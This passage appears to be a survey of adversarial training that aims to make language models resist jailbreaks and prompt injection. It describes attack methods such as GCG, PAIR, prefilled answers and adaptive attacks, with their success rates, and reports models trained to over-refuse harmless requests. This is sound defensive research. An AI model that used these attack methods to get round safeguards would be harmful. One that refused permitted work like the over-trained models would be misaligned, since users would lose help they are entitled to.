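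Failure also means something different for language models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts *label invariance*, the goal for classifiers, with *output safety*, which requires a model to avoid harmful content whatever the prompt. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, where lower is better, and a second language model often judges which answers are harmful. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly, so researchers also need to test whether a model still answers ordinary requests.

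Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Simple algorithms find adversarial images better than people do, but Nasr and colleagues note that human experts still routinely outperform automated attacks on text. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

Mazeika and colleagues adapted adversarial training to language models in 2024 with R2D2, which trains a model on GCG suffixes. Because GCG is so slow, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the model's *embeddings* instead. These are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and an attacker with access to them can change them gradually, like colour values. The method, CAT, replaces the min-max formula with:

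$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log f_{\theta}(y\,|\,x+\delta)+\log f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\,|\,x+\delta)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\Big[\log f_{\theta}(y\,|\,x)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\,|\,x+\delta)$$

In the first expectation, *x* is a harmful request, *y* a refusal and *ŷ* a harmful answer. The attacker tries to make the harmful answer more likely by changing the embedding of each token *i* by at most ε, which was 5–10% of the average size of an embedding. The trainer then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The last term rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because without it the model could learn to refuse everything. The attacker and the trainer optimise different losses, unlike in the original formula, because the attacker tries only to make one harmful answer more likely.

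CAT needs 20 passes through the model to find one attack, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so CAT trains against attacks that users could not type. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the robustness carries over to real text, using GCG and two attacks that write readable prompts, AutoDAN and PAIR. CAT improved average robustness on every model, but PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. A related method, CAPO, keeps the model close to its original behaviour without needing ordinary requests as training data. On Phi-3-Mini, it reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero, but the test used only 40 requests, so the true rate could still be about 7%.

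Fine-tuning a Gemma model in the same way but without attacks did not make it more robust, so the attacks are necessary. A larger ε made the model more robust but less capable, much as a larger β does in TRADES.

### Adversarial training on internal activations

*Latent adversarial training* moves the attack deeper into the model. If *h* stands for the early layers and *g* for the rest, the attacker changes the output of *h*:

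$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L\big(g_{\theta}(h_{\theta}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\qquad\text{where}\quad \delta_i=\arg\min_{\delta}\ L\big(g_{\theta}(h_{\theta}(x_i)+\delta),\,\hat{y}_i\big)$$

The inner problem is now a minimisation, because the attacker lowers the loss on the harmful answer *ŷ* while keeping δ within a size limit. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities instead of removing them. They expect attacks on activations to reach those abilities better than attacks on the input, because activations represent more abstract features.

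They perturbed four layers at once and combined this with embedding attacks and *refusal training*, which uses harmful requests without any attack. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
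| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement, except under PAIR, where it made the model less robust. Adding the attacks lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The Llama-3 experiment did not test embedding attacks alone, so it does not isolate the effect of the latent attacks. Checking by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some prompts still got through and that their automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

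### How the claims fared in later tests

*MixAT* (2025) tests models from earlier papers against several attacks and counts a request as a failure if at least one attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does for images. Its own method rephrases each harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. These are the results for Zephyr-7B. The last column gives the share of harmless requests the model answered in XSTest, a test made up of requests that look risky:

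| Training | Rephrasing attack | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rephrased requests only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

R2D2 and CAT nearly stop GCG, but at least one attack works on most requests. In the PAIR column, the success rate is 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT, which reverses the ranking found by Xhonneux and colleagues, who measured 40% and 10%. PAIR relies on another language model to rewrite prompts, so its results may vary greatly with the setup.

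On Llama-3-8B, the latent-trained model resisted GCG completely, but for 40% of requests, at least one attack worked. After MixAT training, Llama-3-8B answered only 40% of the harmless requests, down from 98%.

Attacks designed for a particular defence succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to 12 recent defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The three defences trained on attack examples were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, so the result does not directly measure CAT or latent training.

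Several methods from 2026 revise the objective further. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to harder adversarial examples. GAIRAT used a similar weighting for images and did very badly under AutoAttack, so this method needs testing with attacks unlike those used in training. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the fixed target answer from latent training and reports better robustness without excessive refusals. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a variant of CAT from a bound on robustness to new prompts.

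### Attack prompts as training data

Rephrased requests count as training data because preparing them doesn't require training the model. In the Zephyr test, training on them alone nearly stopped the rephrasing attack but left GCG with a success rate of 55%. It also preserved the model's usefulness best, with little loss.

A narrow training set can make a model refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that most harmful requests in the usual datasets are commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user asked politely, and it also answered harmful requests that were phrased politely. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained showed some of the same dependence on style.

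Hu and colleagues see this as a lack of coverage. Training on embedding attacks protects the model near each training prompt, but a translated or past-tense version may lie far away. So they generate more prompts with a *diffusion language model*, which models prompts and answers jointly and can work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that might produce it. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and ran CAT on the resulting 1,600. Prompts from this generator transferred between models much better than GCG suffixes, which suggests they expose weaknesses many models share.

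Their theoretical argument resembles the one by Sehwag and colleagues for generated images. If *M* bounds the size of the worst-case loss and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε in total variation, a measure of how much two distributions disagree, then:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\ \le\ 2M\varepsilon$$

With *M* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the average worst-case losses on real and generated prompts differ by at most 0.2. But nobody knows ε for real prompts, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution the theorem describes. Hu and colleagues report substantially better robustness than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Because they select prompts by attacking the target model, their method combines new data with a change to the training mechanism.

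### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models to classify text, which makes it clear when an attack has succeeded. Their Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. Without adversarial training, the benefit of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

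Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues made 200 new adversarial examples against the current model and trained on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round required more.

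Model size also affected how well robustness carried over to unseen attacks. The attacks used in training added tokens to the end of the text. When the attacker instead inserted the tokens 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens inserted at the beginning.

For a model of fixed size, the attacker has the advantage. If the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needs less than double the computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Larger models reduced this advantage, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack, though the trend would have to continue well beyond the model sizes they tested.

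Results for chat models are mixed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a test of models with 7 to 70 billion weights that found no link between size and robustness within a family. In another study, GCG's success rose from about 33% to 55% as DeepSeek-distilled models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also concludes that size does not predict robustness, but it compares only seven models, from five developers with different training methods.

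*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison by using the same training data recipe for models of three sizes. Average vulnerability to jailbreaks fell from 0.784 with 150 million weights to 0.703 with 300 million and 0.491 with a billion. These models are far smaller than most chat models, but the result fits Howe and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. They offered this explanation because larger models were consistently more robust in their own test of chat models.

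### Changing the model's structure

Few studies change a language model's architecture to make it more robust. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that very few architectural methods exist for separating instructions from *data*, the material that a model should process but not obey. A standard model uses the same embedding for a token in both roles, so it has to infer the role from context. Learning a second set of embeddings would double the number of weights in the embedding layer and require large amounts of text in which each token is labeled as instruction or data. Ordinary web text doesn't have these labels.

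ASIDE avoids this by rotating the embeddings of data tokens. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), a rotation of 90 degrees. This adds no weights, and the model learns to use the difference during ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial examples. Zverev and colleagues compared it with a standard model that marks the two roles with special tokens. The prompt-injection success rates below are averages over six models:

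| Benchmark | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

Both versions had the same kind of fine-tuning, so the difference between them is good evidence that the design has an effect. When the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, the model followed it almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation itself matters. The benefit varies by model. On the unfamiliar StruQ attacks, the success rate fell from 24.3% to 10.8% for Mistral-7B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama-2-7B. These attacks were standard benchmark prompts and were not designed to defeat the rotation. ASIDE also works only when the data is marked as separate from the instructions, so it offers no obvious protection when the user's own instruction is the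 harmful request.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that models cannot completely prevent prompt injection if they represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. If this is correct, it is a reason to change the architecture, but it does not rule out large improvements through training.

### Robust image encoders in vision-language models

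The methods for images transfer most directly to models that accept pictures as well as text. Many of these *vision-language models* use CLIP's image encoder to turn a picture into features for the language model. *Robust CLIP* (2024) trains this encoder adversarially, without labels, and uses it in place of the original. The language model needs no retraining, but the method protects only against altered images, not against harmful text. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) reports further gains over earlier robust encoders.

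Both methods adapt an encoder that has already been trained. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet greatly reduces CLIP's performance on clean images, and instead trains adversarially from the start of pre-training. The resulting robustness carries over to LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses the encoder. But robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust CLIP on classification, segmentation and questions about images, and found that it did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.
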